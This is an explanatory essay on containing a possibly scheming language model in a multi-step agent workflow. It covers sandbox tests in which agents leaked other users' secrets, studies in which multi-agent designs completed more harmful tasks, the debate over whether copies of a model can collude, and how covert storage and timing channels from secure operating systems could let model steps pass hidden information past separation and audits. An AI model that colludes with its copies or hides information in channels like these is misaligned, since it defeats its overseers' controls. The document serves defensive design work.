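One sandbox around the whole workflow isn't enough, because it can protect the computer from the agent without separating the agent's users or skills from each other. NemoClaw's sandbox, for example, blocked four of the five attacks on the host system and its configuration but none of the five on internal separation. The company would have the same problem if it put steps A, B and C in one container with a common folder.

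The main tests used an open-weight Qwen model, and a stronger model, GPT-5.5, did somewhat better. With GPT-5.5, IronClaw retrieved another user's secret but returned only a redacted version, while OpenClaw still disclosed one. In the IronClaw test, the model itself withheld the secret, and a company that suspects its model of scheming can't count on it to do that.

### Steps that see only part of the task

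If the company gives each step its own storage and passes on only the handoff message, each step has very little information about the task as a whole. That makes it harder for a scheming step to misuse information, but also harder for an honest step to notice that something is wrong.

Hagag and colleagues measured a version of this problem with malicious users rather than a scheming model. They used 100 harmful browser tasks, 160 requests for malicious code and 44 harmful desktop tasks. The system prompts contained no safety instructions, so any refusal came from the model's training.

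They compared 13 designs. The baseline was a single agent with every tool. Six designs put an orchestrator in charge of either one executor or two to four specialists, with the tools divided among the specialists. Two more used four specialists without an orchestrator. One was a chain, in which each specialist received the previous one's output in a fixed order, and the other was a mesh, in which any specialist could delegate to any other. The remaining four designs used either an orchestrator or a mesh, and gave the agents access to either their own past reasoning or everyone's actions and reasoning.

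The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks completed with GPT-4o in some of these designs.

| Design | Browser | Malicious code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator, one executor, general plan | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Orchestrator, two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator, four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Same, with shared history | 33.0% | 23.8% | 9.1% |
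| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |
| Same, with shared history | 8.0% | 15.0% | 18.2% |

Most of the multi-agent designs completed more harmful tasks than the single agent, but none was the safest or the most dangerous on all three collections. The chain, which most resembles the complaints workflow, did worse than the single agent on all three. The desktop figures need some caution because 4.5% is only two tasks and 15.9% is seven.

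Ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the risk. The single agent completed 92.9% of harmless browser tasks, while the designs with an orchestrator and specialists completed 95.2% to 97.6%. A developer who looked only at these scores would have picked one of the orchestrator designs, which were about three or four times as likely as the single agent to complete a harmful task.

Hagag and colleagues attribute much of the effect to dividing the task. A specialist told to fill in one field of a form has little reason to object, even if the completed form would serve a fraud. In the code-writing chain, the specialists design, write, review and test code as engineers would, so a harmful request can look like a normal specification by the time it reaches the later ones. In the browser tests, members of the mesh could see the overall goal and refused 78% of the harmful tasks at the planning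 stage, which fits this explanation.

This can't be the whole explanation, because refusals at the planning stage fell from 75% to 45% on the browser tasks with four specialists, even though the orchestrator still read the full request. Showing the specialists the complete history didn't help. Handing out work may itself make the orchestrator less likely to question the request, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

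Safety training makes a large difference. GPT-5.4 completed no more than 3% of the harmful browser tasks and 1.2% of the code tasks in any design. Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model, completed 9% of the browser tasks when working alone and 40% with two specialists. GPT-5.4 was less reliable on the desktop tasks, completing 11.4% alone and 15.9% under some forms of delegation.

Whether a narrow context helps the company depends on whom it distrusts. If step C could see the customer records, an honest model might notice that the report identifies somebody and refuse to publish it. With only the report and an instruction to publish, the model may have no way to tell. If the model may be scheming, it still makes sense to keep the records from C, because the company couldn't rely on the model to refuse. But if the model is honest and a malicious employee controls its instructions, the reset could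 remove a useful check.

### The same weights in every step

Even with separate storage and clean contexts, steps A, B and C run on the same weights, so they share the knowledge and habits the model acquired in training. They tend to respond alike to identical inputs. When their inputs differ, they may still act in compatible ways, because each copy of the model can predict the others by considering what it would do in their place. Similarly, two siblings who lose each other in a shop may both go to the entrance without having arranged it.

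Sharing weights doesn't let step C know what step A has read, because the weights contain nothing about this year's complaint records unless the developer has trained the model on them. Even if C knows how A tends to behave, information has to pass between them for C to know what A found.

Shared weights also don't increase a channel's capacity, because the definition of capacity already allows the sender and receiver to agree in advance on the best way to use the channel. But copies of a model might come closer to that limit without agreeing beforehand, which makes the worst case more plausible.

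Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in 2022 that designers can prevent AI systems from colluding. He thought many AI safety researchers assumed that highly capable systems would collude, and so neglected designs that get trustworthy results from several systems that nobody fully trusts. He focused mainly on question-answering systems that might jointly deceive people, but his argument also applies to leaks.

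According to Drexler, collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, interact repeatedly and know these facts about their situation. It becomes harder with more systems, especially if a single defector can spoil the plan. Different histories and objectives also make it harder, as do restricted communication and one-off decisions in which each system sees little of what the others do. Designers can also withhold information about the wider situation from the systems.

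Drexler argued that many of these conditions are good engineering anyway. People who want reliable answers have reason to use different systems to propose and criticise them, and to restrict communication so that the parts don't depend on each other unnecessarily. A fixed model that handles each problem separately has no shared history to build on.

In 2023 Drexler applied the idea to language models, proposing that each should have a specific role in a bounded task, with set inputs and a limited range of actions. Persistent memory weakens this arrangement because it lets one task affect another. Drexler accepted persistent memory for some work, such as adding engineering designs to a shared library, but wanted people to be able to interpret and audit the stored information.

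Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, was unconvinced. He argued that overseers should not expect to stop twenty systems from cooperating if the systems are much smarter than they are and would all gain by it. The systems could model one another's reasoning and cooperate with those likely to reciprocate. He accepted that some sets of systems would fail to cooperate, possibly including relatively weak ones built with current methods. But he doubted that such weak systems could do enough to prevent a catastrophe from stronger ones.

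Another critic argued that a copy may have no reason to act against another copy if it treats both decisions as, in effect, its own. This objection fits the complaints workflow more closely. The critic knew of no way to train a model to regard its copy as a stranger, and pointed out that even different language models share a lot of knowledge because they learn from much of the same text.

Drexler replied that he had claimed only some arrangements would prevent collusion, so examples of arrangements that fail didn't refute him. The critic found this standard unhelpful because people have to decide which approaches are likely to work. Drexler agreed that likelihood matters, but saw his approach as a complement to making individual models more trustworthy.

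He conceded that copies may give the same deceptive answer to the same question and support each other's deceptions when the questions differ. For some purposes, he said, a system must therefore treat any number of copies as a single source of information. But he thought designers could constrain them. Restricting communication can prevent any coordination that depends on new shared knowledge, and denying copies a common clock can prevent them from coordinating the timing of their actions. Auditors can also restart a copy from a saved state and test it repeatedly under different conditions, which makes some deceptions risky. And many roles, such as critic or auditor, call for a different model.

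The complaints workflow gives its steps limited roles and separate contexts but uses one model throughout. Given Drexler's concession, the company shouldn't count step B's approval of step A's extract as an independent check. Drexler's point about communication is stronger, because copies of the model can't coordinate around the contents of the records unless some information about those contents gets through. His defence therefore depends on how tightly the company can restrict the handoff messages.

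Using another developer's model for step B would add some diversity, though nobody in this exchange measured how much is enough. Models from several developers showed similar misconduct in the simulations of the July hacking incident, so changing developers doesn't guarantee different behaviour. Even an honest replacement might pass on something harmful without recognising it, as GPT-4o's specialists did when they received one instruction at a time.

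## How hidden channels were found and measured in operating systems

Before a company can restrict what passes between steps A, B and C, it has to find every route between them, including routes that weren't built to carry information, like the disk quota on Millen's kernel. Designers of secure operating systems had to do the same, because the Orange Book made it a condition of the higher security ratings. For a B2 rating, a developer had to search thoroughly for covert storage channels. B3 added timing channels to the search, and A1, the top rating, also required formal methods. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), from the National Computer Security Center, explains how to search for these channels and estimate how much information each can carry.

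### Storage, timing and noise

The disk quota is a storage channel because it carries information through stored state. A shared processor can create a timing channel because one program may wait longer when another is busy. The waiting program needs a clock or another time reference to notice the delay.

The National Computer Security Center acknowledged that the distinction between storage and timing channels has no fundamental basis in theory, and kept it only because the Orange Book used it. Millen recalls a disk-arm channel that fit both descriptions. The distinction still has some practical use, because taking away a program's clock can hinder a timing channel but does nothing about a storage channel that uses a disk quota.

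*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes covert channels as typically a side effect of software working properly. Unix, for example, won't delete a directory that still has files in it, so a less cleared user can learn from a failed deletion that a more highly cleared user has put files there. Designers could change this rule, but that would break programs that rely on it. Any system that shares processors and memory also has timing channels, which designers can't remove by changing a rule.

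A channel is noiseless if the receiver reads every signal correctly, regardless of what anyone else does on the machine. The directory channel can be noiseless, because the two programs can use a directory that no one else can access. A shared processor gives a noisy channel, because any third program that uses it changes the delays. Error-correcting codes can make a noisy channel reliable, but they add redundant signals and so lower the rate.

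How much noise matters can depend entirely on what the receiver knows. Millen, in *Covert Channel Capacity*, a paper from 1987, imagined a machine that stores a single bit. Any input from any user flips the bit, and everyone can see it. Suppose one user wants to know whether another has made an odd or an even number of inputs since the last look. If the observer knows what everyone else did, the bit gives the answer, and the capacity is 1 bit per look. If everyone else's inputs are equally likely to come to an odd or an even number, and the observer can neither see nor control them, the bit reveals nothing and the capacity is zero. Between these extremes the capacity is

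C = 1 − H(q)

where q is the probability that the others made an even number of inputs, and H(q) is the entropy of that odd-or-even outcome. Noninterference rejects the machine in every case, because it doesn't assume that the other users act independently of the observer.

### The shared resource matrix

By the early 1980s researchers knew many examples of covert channels, but their methods for finding new ones were mostly ad hoc. Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) offered a systematic search that works on a description in English, a formal specification or the finished code.

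He began with the minimum conditions for a storage channel. Both programs must have access to the same attribute of a shared resource, such as a file's size or whether it is locked. The sender must be able to change the attribute, and the receiver must be able to detect the change. There must also be some way to start the exchange and keep its events in order. For a timing channel, both programs need a time reference, and the sender must be able to affect the receiver's response time.

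The matrix has a row for each shared attribute and a column for each operation that programs can perform. In Kemmerer's example system, a program has to open a file before reading it and lock it before writing to it, and it can't lock a file that any program has open. Part of the matrix looks like this:

| Attribute of the file | Write | Read | Lock | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | M, (R) | R | | |
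| Whether it is locked | R | (R) | R, M | R |
| Which programs have it open | (R) | R | R | R, M |

R means the operation reads the attribute, and M means it modifies it. The brackets mark indirect reads, which the analyst adds in a second pass. For example, writing to a file checks the file's lock, and a program could have set that lock only if no program had the file open. The write therefore depends indirectly on the list of programs that have the file open, even though it doesn't check that list itself. The analyst repeats this pass until no new entries appear.

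Only a row with both an R and an M can hold a channel. For each read in such a row, the analyst looks for a reason to dismiss it. The two programs may already have permission to communicate, the read may reveal nothing useful, or the sender and receiver may be the same program. Any read left is a potential channel. In Kemmerer's full matrix, five attributes were both read and modified, and two of them could carry information: whether a file is locked, and which programs have it open. The second is a potential channel because a program allowed only to read the file can change which programs have it open, and a program allowed only to write to the file can detect that change.

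The search can miss channels if the description of the system is incomplete. Kemmerer noted that an English description may leave out the limits of a real machine, such as a list that can fill up and cause an error that another program detects. The National Computer Security Center reported a test of this on Secure Xenix, a version of Unix hardened for government use. Analysts built a matrix for three internal variables from the system's reference manuals and compared it with an automated analysis of the source code. The matrix built from the manuals missed about half the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another.

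By contrast, automated flow analysis, which builds on Denning's rules, misses no flow in the code or specification it covers, but it raises many false alarms. In the secure system SCOMP, analysts found 68 flows they could not prove safe, of which only 14 caused covert channels. In a program of about twenty lines, one tool flagged 117 flows as illegal, and all but one were false alarms. The matrix avoids a major source of these errors because it doesn't require a security label for every internal variable.

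According to Millen, people also liked the matrix because they could use it with only a summary of the system's commands, though he didn't recommend this. A careful search took much more work. Analysts needed two programmer-years to apply a related method by hand to the source code of Secure Xenix. UC Davis' *Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) still lists the matrix among the standard detection methods.

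### Potential and real channels

A potential channel is real if somebody can describe a sequence of events, possible on the running system, in which one program makes the change and another detects it. Many potential channels fail this test. The National Computer Security Center gives the example of internal code used for both reading and writing. Some of its branches run only during a write, so a program doing a read can never use a flow through those branches, even though the analysis lists it.

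In another example from Secure Xenix, starting a new process changes a count in the system's table of open files. The matrix would correctly mark this as a modification, but no other program can tell that the count has changed, so the operation is useless for signalling. Other cases depend on the state of the system. For example, a command may free disk space only if a file already exists.

Analysts have to make these judgements by hand. Kemmerer thought the step required "imagination and insight into the system being analyzed", which makes it hard to know when the search is complete. The work is still manageable, because there are usually far fewer potential channels than flows.

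A channel that is real in this sense may still never have leaked anything. Millen recalls that the subject was so sensitive that for many years nobody would say whether a malicious party had ever tried to exploit one. At a workshop in the 1990s, the cryptographer Bob Morris finally confirmed that someone had tried.

### Counting the possible transmissions

Once evaluators have found a real channel, they need its capacity to decide what to do about it. The 1993 guide recommends a method that Millen published in 1989, based on Claude Shannon's information theory:

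C = lim (log₂ N(t)) / t, as t grows without limit

N(t) is the number of different transmissions that last exactly t, so log₂ N(t) is the most bits one of them can carry. Dividing by t gives a rate, and its limit as t grows is the rate the channel can sustain.

A signal lamp shows how the count works. Suppose a short flash lasts one second and a long flash lasts two, with no gaps. Every sequence starts with one or the other, so the number of sequences that fill t seconds is

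N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2)

One sequence fills one second, two fill two seconds, three fill three seconds, and 89 fill ten. Over longer times, the factor by which the count grows each second approaches a constant, x. Substituting xᵗ for the count in the equation gives 1 = x⁻¹ + x⁻², so x is about 1.618 and the capacity is log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits per second.

If half the flashes were long, the average flash would last 1.5 seconds and the rate would be 0.67 bits per second. This simpler estimate is below the true capacity because a sender can use the short flash more often.

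### The Secure Xenix inode table

The guide applies the method to a table in Secure Xenix that tracks inodes, the records describing files. Programs with different clearances share this table, which holds a limited number of entries. For the calculation, the table has two states, full and not full.

The analysts timed the relevant operations on an IBM PS/2 Model 80, a desktop computer of the late 1980s. Opening a file took 12 milliseconds, closing one took 0.2, and switching from one program to another took 3. Each bit requires two switches. Adding up the operations for each case gives four transition times:

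| Table before | Table after | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 18 ms |
| Full | Not full | 18.4 ms |
| Not full | Not full | 18.2 ms |
| Not full | Full | 30 ms |

The slowest transition, for instance, includes two file openings and two switches, which makes 24 + 6 = 30 milliseconds.

Let F(t) be the number of possible transmissions of duration t that start with the table full, and G(t) the number that start with it not full. Every transmission begins with one of the two transitions available in its starting state, so

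F(t) = F(t − 18) + G(t − 18.4)

G(t) = F(t − 30) + G(t − 18.2)

Over long periods both counts grow by the same factor x each millisecond, so F(t) behaves like a·x^t and G(t) like b·x^t, where a and b are constants. Substituting these and dividing by x^t gives

a(1 − x^−18) = b·x^−18.4

b(1 − x^−18.2) = a·x^−30

Multiplying the two equations and cancelling a and b leaves

(1 − x^−18)(1 − x^−18.2) = x^−48.4

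The largest solution is x ≈ 1.03356, so the number of possible transmissions grows by about 3.4% every millisecond. (The guide prints this number with an extra zero after the decimal point, but the capacity it gives matches the correct value.) The capacity is log₂ x, or about 0.0476 bits per millisecond, which is 47.6 bits per second. At that rate, sending a page's maximum of 24,000 bits would take about 8.4 minutes.

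In 1988, Chii-Ren Tsai and Virgil Gligor published an informal formula that assumes zeros and ones are equally common and divides one bit by the average transition time. The four transition times average 21.15 milliseconds, so the formula gives 47.28 bits per second, less than 1% below Millen's figure.

The two methods agree closely here because three of the four times are nearly equal. In the National Computer Security Center's experience with Secure Xenix, the methods differed by at most 20% when zeros and ones took similar times. The gap can be much larger if designers slow down only some operations. A sender can then favour the fast ones, so the simple average understates the capacity.

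The calculation uses 12 milliseconds as the time to open a file whether the attempt succeeds or fails, although the guide elsewhere describes failed attempts as always quicker. If they were quicker on this machine, the true capacity would be somewhat above 47.6.

### Why evaluators assumed the worst

The analysts calculated the inode figure as an upper limit from the times of individual operations. They assumed that only the sender and receiver were running, that every signal arrived correctly, and that the two programs spent no time coordinating.

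Other programs can reduce a channel's rate by up to about 75%, according to the National Computer Security Center. But the reduction depends on the kind of system and how busy it is, so an evaluator can't promise it to a customer who may use the machine alone at night. Activity that looks random to an evaluator may also be known to the receiver, as Millen's one-bit machine shows. Coordination takes time too, but the sender and receiver choose their method privately, so the evaluator can't predict how long it will take. Leaving out both effects ensures that the resulting rate is a maximum.

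Evaluators also had to time the fastest operations that could actually carry the signal. *Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems* (Shieh, 1999) reports that in Trusted Xenix, the successor to Secure Xenix, the command that changes a file's size takes 0.4 milliseconds to enlarge a file and 420 milliseconds to shrink it. Only shrinking affects the count of free disk blocks, so an evaluator who used the faster time for a channel based on that count would make one of its operations look about a thousand times faster than it is.

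Switching times were harder to measure because other processes could run in between and each switch changed the test conditions. The Center recommended repeating the measurement perhaps a hundred thousand times and taking the minimum. It also wanted evaluators to record the machine's configuration, since even a different amount of memory could alter the results. All measurements had to be repeatable so that independent evaluators could check them.

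Actual rates were lower than the estimates. Shieh found that noise and load from other users reduced them. In many cases, using up a shared resource slowed the whole system so much that no information could get through within a second.

Worst-case figures for timing channels could be much higher than 47.6 bits per second. Kemmerer calculated a maximum of 6,369 bits per second for an idealised processor-sharing channel with a switching time of one millisecond. This figure assumes that the switching time never varies, and he warned that variation would quickly reduce the number of signals a receiver could tell apart.

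### Several channels at once

A system with many slow channels may leak faster than any one of them could alone. Programs can use several channels in turn before handing over control, which spreads the time spent switching over several bits. For the inode table channel, switching takes 6 of the 18 milliseconds in the fastest transition. Programs may also be able to use several channels at once, especially on a machine with more than one processor.

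The National Computer Security Center suggested a rough way to account for channels used in combination. The evaluator sets the switching time to zero and adds the capacities of channels used at the same time. The Orange Book didn't require this calculation, but the Center advised evaluators to consider combined channels.

Adding the capacities gives an upper limit that real channels often fall short of, because they depend on one another. Shieh examined the operation that creates a file, which checks three shared resources in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. Three independent yes-or-no results would have eight combinations and could carry 3 bits. This operation has only four outcomes, a failure at one of the three checks or success, so it can carry at most 2. In general, if an operation checks N resources in sequence and every outcome takes the same time T, the combined capacity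 is

C = log₂(N + 1) / T

Some channels don't fit a small diagram of states. For example, a counter that the system increases at each event can rise by any amount between two observations. Shieh showed that reading more bits from each change raises the rate only up to a point, because larger changes take longer to make. *On the computation of covert channel capacity* (2010) gives upper and lower bounds on capacity, and exact results in some cases, for a more general class of machines whose behaviour can vary even when the input is the same.

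### Applying the methods to an agent workflow

Much of this also applies to the complaints workflow, because the orchestrating program and the system it runs on are ordinary software. The company knows which tools each step may call, so it can list the folders, logs, caches and quotas that those tools touch and check the list against its own source code. A matrix with tool calls as columns and shared state as rows would show anything that step A can change and step C can detect. The company can also time its file operations much as the Xenix analysts did.

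This is much harder if a step can run arbitrary code, because the relevant operations then include everything the operating system offers to a program, not just a few named tools. A model hosted by another company raises a similar problem, since its provider may run caches and queues that the customer knows about only from documentation. The Xenix comparison is a reason to be cautious about relying on such documentation.

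The workflow also meets one of Kemmerer's conditions more easily than an old shared computer did. Millen thought covert channels were hard to exploit partly because an intruder had to plant a program among the secrets and run a cooperating receiver at the same time. In the workflow, the orchestrating program starts the steps in a known order, and the same model runs in all of them. If the company suspects the model of scheming, it should treat a potential channel as real unless it can show the channel won't work.

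The language model causes the first serious difficulty because its timing is hard to repeat. Its replies to the same request can differ in length and so take different amounts of time, and a shared server adds further delays. An independent evaluator can't expect to reproduce the time of a particular reply the way one could reproduce the time taken to open a file. The evaluator also can't safely count all this variation as noise that reduces the channel's capacity, because the model partly controls how long its replies are. For handoffs, the company can avoid the difficulty by releasing each message on a fixed schedule. The orchestrating program, whose timing an evaluator can measure, would then determine when step C receives each message, instead of the model.

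Free text is a harder problem because nobody can list all the messages that step B might plausibly write, whereas the inode table has only two states and four transitions. The evaluator can still count every possible string of characters, which gives the 24,000-bit limit for a page. To reduce that number to what readable text could carry, Millen's method would need a description of which texts the model can produce and how likely a reader is to accept them.

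An analyst also can't easily rule out a potential channel in the text. On Secure Xenix, analysts could rule one out by showing that starting a process changed nothing another program could see. In the agent workflow, step C receives every word of the handoff, so the analyst would have to show that none of step B's wording choices could convey information to another copy of the same model.

A rate per second may be the wrong measure here as well, since a run of the workflow may pass just one message from B to C. The National Computer Security Center noted that capacity normally applies to channels that can operate indefinitely, but it advised evaluators not to ignore a channel that transfers a large, fixed amount of information and then disappears. For a single handoff, the company needs a limit in bits per message, and it can calculate a small limit only if it restricts what the message may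 contain.

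## How channel capacity was reduced, and what it cost

A developer who had found a covert channel and calculated its capacity could remove it, slow it down, or leave it open and record its use. The National Computer Security Center's 1993 guide covers all three. Removal gives the strongest protection, but if it means programs can no longer share disks, memory and processors, the system becomes less efficient.

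### Removing what programs share

The simplest remedy is to give each security level its own fixed part of a resource. If Millen's highly cleared program had had its own disk quota, using it up would have revealed nothing to the other program. Fixed shares waste resources, because one level can run out of space while another has plenty to spare. But the waste isn't always large. On Unix, designers could give each security level its own set of names for the objects that programs use to exchange messages, with no significant slowdown.

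A system can't divide a memory bus this way, but it can let programs at different security levels use the bus at different times. On a machine with several processors, the scheduler can do this by running only programs of the same level at any moment. This wastes little processor time when programs of one level tend to run together, but if every waiting program has a different level, all but one of the processors sit idle.

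Sometimes designers can change a feature instead. An operating system that charges users for processor time has the same problem as Lampson's bill. It can either impose the same fixed limits on everyone or total the charges separately for each security level. The Center thought neither would cause much trouble.

*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, which Norman Proctor and Peter Neumann wrote in 1992, argues that designers should remove every channel and stop settling for slow ones. In their view, slowing a channel only makes a malicious user wait longer for answers than an honest one. The most efficient way to divide processor time is to follow demand from moment to moment, but this inherently creates a channel. They described three alternatives that don't:

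| Allocation | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Each level gets a fixed time slot | A slot can go idle while other levels wait |
| Delayed | A higher level borrows time that a lower one isn't using, and the lower one can reclaim it | Free time takes as long to obtain as borrowed time, to hide the difference |
| Manual | Operators or users' logins determine the shares | Shares follow expected demand, which may be wrong |

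Proctor and Neumann wanted systems in which each processor handles a single security level, while disk drives and network units are designed to serve several levels. Millen recalls that nobody built their disk server, and suspects that sponsors preferred "the comforting cliche that it couldn't be done".

They made one large exception, which is that no design can automatically lower the classification of data and avoid every covert channel, because other information may travel with the data. The company with the complaint records can give steps A, B and C separate machines and fixed budgets, which would remove much of what the steps share. But publishing the report means declassifying information, so the company can't remove the channel from B to C without giving up the report.

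### Adding noise and delay

Most systems numbered new processes in order, so a program could learn something about other programs' activity from the numbers, at 10 to 500 bits per second. Adding noise by choosing unused numbers at random could make that capacity negligible with almost no slowdown, provided there were enough numbers to choose from.

Developers could run extra programs that change a shared resource at random, but this would reduce a channel's capacity by at most about 75% and would slow the whole machine. In Secure Xenix, the maximum reduction would take the inode table channel from 47.6 bits per second to about 12.

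Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, worked out the trade-off for a database that accepts an update only if every user with a copy agrees. One user's refusal can carry information to another, and random refusals by the rest obscure it. If there are 15 users and each refuses at random with probability p, an honest update needs an average of

1 / (1 − p)¹⁵

attempts. With no random refusals, the channel can carry 1 bit per attempt. At p = 10%, its capacity falls to about 0.15 bits, but an honest update takes 4.9 attempts. At 30%, the capacity is only about 0.005 bits, and an honest update takes 211.

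Delays slow legitimate programs less if designers attach them to events those programs rarely trigger. A legitimate program rarely finds the inode table full, so the system can delay only the error message that reports a full table. The delay has to be long, though. With the Secure Xenix timings, adding two seconds to every failed attempt to open a file reduces the rate to about 1 bit per second if zeros and ones are equally common. But a sender can use the signals that avoid the delay more often, and by Millen's method the capacity is still about 2.5 bits per second. Reducing it to 1 bit per second takes a delay of about 6.3 seconds, which also slows legitimate programs whenever the table is full.

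Delays are also awkward to place. If many operations share a routine, a delay there must be long enough to limit the fastest channel that uses it, which slows the other operations more than necessary. Separate delays for each operation avoid this but need more code. The Center advised developers to make delays adjustable, partly because the same operating system can leak faster on faster hardware. Millen saw a much cruder version in use, a single setting that added a chosen number of milliseconds to every system call.

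### Fuzzy time

Designers can also hinder timing channels by making a program's clocks less accurate. Hu, at Digital Equipment Corporation, developed a set of techniques called fuzzy time for the VAX security kernel, which ran virtual machines on the company's VAX computers. The kernel passed interrupts, data and other events to programs only at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds. Fuzzy time slowed the system by 5–6%, and the National Computer Security Center considered it practical even where performance mattered a lot.

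*Modelling a Fuzzy Time System* (Trostle, 1993) predicted that a channel of roughly 50 bits per second would remain at the VAX kernel's settings, and suggested countermeasures that included redesigning the scheduler. Fuzzy time became harder to apply on later hardware because x86 processors give programs a precise cycle counter. *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen* (Vattikonda, Das and Shacham, 2011) addressed that problem for virtual machines in the cloud. More recently, researchers working on time protection have tried to stop programs from sharing the hardware that causes the delays.

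In an agent workflow, random timing has to vary by about as much as the differences it hides. An interval of 20 milliseconds is long compared with opening a file on Secure Xenix, which took 12 milliseconds. A language model may take seconds or minutes to reply, so hiding differences in its timing could require much longer intervals. Releasing step B's messages on a fixed schedule hides how long step B worked, but makes the quickest job take as long as the slowest.

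### The pump

Bell and LaPadula's rules allow a system with lower clearance to send messages to one with higher clearance. The sender needs acknowledgements to know that its messages arrived. Without acknowledgements, messages can be lost when the receiver crashes or falls behind. But the timing of acknowledgements depends on the system with higher clearance, so it can carry information back down. Kang and Moskowitz of the US Naval Research Laboratory proposed a solution in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (1993).

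The pump is a trusted device between the two systems. It stores each message in a buffer, acknowledges it to the sender, and delivers it to the receiver separately. As long as the buffer has space, the pump can acknowledge a new message without waiting for the receiver. If the buffer is full, the sender must wait for the receiver to take a message, and the timing of the acknowledgment can leak information again.

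The pump adds a random delay to its acknowledgements to keep the buffer from filling up. It keeps a running average of the receiver's recent response times and sets the average delay so that the sender transmits about as fast as the receiver accepts messages. An honest sender loses almost no speed, because the receiver couldn't have accepted its messages any faster. The receiver can still influence the running average, but only slowly, and the random delays obscure the effect.

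If the fixed overhead for a message is L, Kang and Moskowitz put the capacity of an ordinary link at no more than 1/L. For the pump, their limit is

C = 1 / (nL)

where n is the number of messages the buffer can hold. With an overhead of 10 milliseconds, an ordinary link could leak up to 100 bits per second. A buffer for 100 messages would bring the limit down to 1. For the most complicated case, they argued that the limit was reasonable but didn't fully prove it.

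People must also be willing to trust the pump. Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck later described more than ten years of work on it, including difficulties with manufacturing and certification.

In the complaints workflow, a pump could bring new forms in from the website without letting step A's pace reveal much to outsiders. It wouldn't help with the message from B to C, which goes in the other direction and can leak information through its contents.

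### Recording who used a channel

Auditing leaves a channel open but is meant to discourage people from using it. The records have to show that somebody used the channel and identify both the sender and the receiver. Auditing doesn't deter users who can evade it, and frequent false alarms make real leaks hard to pick out.

An auditor can estimate how much information leaked, but even an accurate audit generally can't show what it was. The sender may have encrypted the information, and an auditor can't distinguish encrypted data from noise by inspecting the records. Only a constant stream of zeros or ones is certain to be noise.

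Detecting use of the channels was also difficult, because legitimate programs make the same system calls and one call may affect several channels. Standard audit records listed the program, the file and the result, but not the internal variable that made the channel possible. The Center considered auditing impractical for some timing channels. The Orange Book required only that systems be able to audit storage channels, so an operator could leave auditing off, which weakened the deterrent.

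An agent workflow makes some of this easier, because the orchestrating program can keep a full copy of every handoff message and knows which step sent it. But every honest run also uses the handoff, so its use doesn't indicate a leak. Deterrence is also doubtful, because it works only if whoever uses the channel fears the consequences of discovery, and the company can't assume that a scheming model does.

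### The Orange Book's thresholds

The Orange Book's section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* gave developers some figures for judging a channel:

| Capacity | Guidance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | High, and inappropriate in a system that claims to be secure | Many computer terminals ran at about this speed |
| Under 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings | Some slow channels are deeply built into a design and could be very costly to reduce |
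| Over 0.1 bits per second | The system should be able to audit use, wherever possible | Auditing need not harm performance, and it lets administrators detect and respond to serious leaks |

By these figures, the inode table channel on Secure Xenix was too fast to accept without an attempt to reduce its capacity. A directory-based channel on the same system had a capacity of 0.512 bits per second, so it was acceptable in most settings but needed an audit capability.

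The reasons for these limits, such as the speed of a terminal, have little to do with how much harm a leak would do. In 1993 the National Computer Security Center acknowledged that no specific policy justified the figures of 1 and 0.1 bits per second, and it argued that the right limits depend on where people use a system. A channel of 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second might be acceptable on a machine that handles only Top Secret and Secret information, if nothing can leak below Secret, but it could be unacceptable if people with much lower clearances also use the machine.

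### An image archive and an encryption key

The Center's guide uses two cases to show how much the limits can vary. One is an archive of up to 10,000 classified satellite images of crops. Each image is 512 × 512 pixels at eight bits per pixel, or about 2.1 million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would take about three and a half minutes to leak one image and could leak roughly 17 in an hour, or less than 0.2% of the archive. The Center considered this threat negligible, partly because auditors would probably notice a channel that ran for so long. It was willing to accept a rate 100 times higher than the rate the Orange Book called high.

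This reasoning works if the images are about equally valuable, which may be fair for pictures of crops. But an hour would be enough for someone who wanted 17 particular images.

The other case is a 64-bit encryption key that stays in use for an eight-hour session. At 0.1 bits per second, the whole key leaks in 640 seconds, or just under 11 minutes, and is exposed for nearly all of its life. The Orange Book didn't even ask for auditing below that rate. To stop the whole key from leaking before it expires, the rate R must satisfy

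R < S / T

where S is the size of the secret in bits and T is its lifetime in seconds. Here the limit is 64 / 28,800, or about 0.0022 bits per second, and the Center suggested 0.002. The rate it accepted for the images is five million times higher.

Even a limit of 0.002 bits per second is too high. Over eight hours, 57.6 of the key's 64 bits could leak, leaving fewer than 100 possible keys to try. A safe limit has to keep most of the key secret until the key expires.

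Proctor and Neumann also accepted slow channels for secrets that would lose their value before they could leak, such as short-lived tactical information. They doubted that this applied to many installations, because most security officers care whether a secret leaks and not just how quickly.

For short secrets, capacity can be misleading. Moskowitz and Kang imagined a channel that takes one second to carry its first bit, two seconds for the next, then four, then eight, and so on. Its capacity is zero because the average rate falls towards zero, yet it delivers a four-bit message without error in 15 seconds. They proposed using a "small message criterion" alongside capacity, which would specify how long a message a system may leak, in how much time and how accurately.

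### Current rules and agent workflows

By 1999 the Orange Book's figures looked dated. Millen traced the threshold of 100 bits per second to the ASR-33 teletype, by then a rarity, and noted that hardware had nearly unavoidable channels of thousands of bits per second. But even 1 bit per second could be too fast, since a 512-bit encryption key would leak in under nine minutes. Bob Morris also confirmed that someone had tried to exploit a covert channel, so designers couldn't dismiss the problem as a laboratory curiosity.

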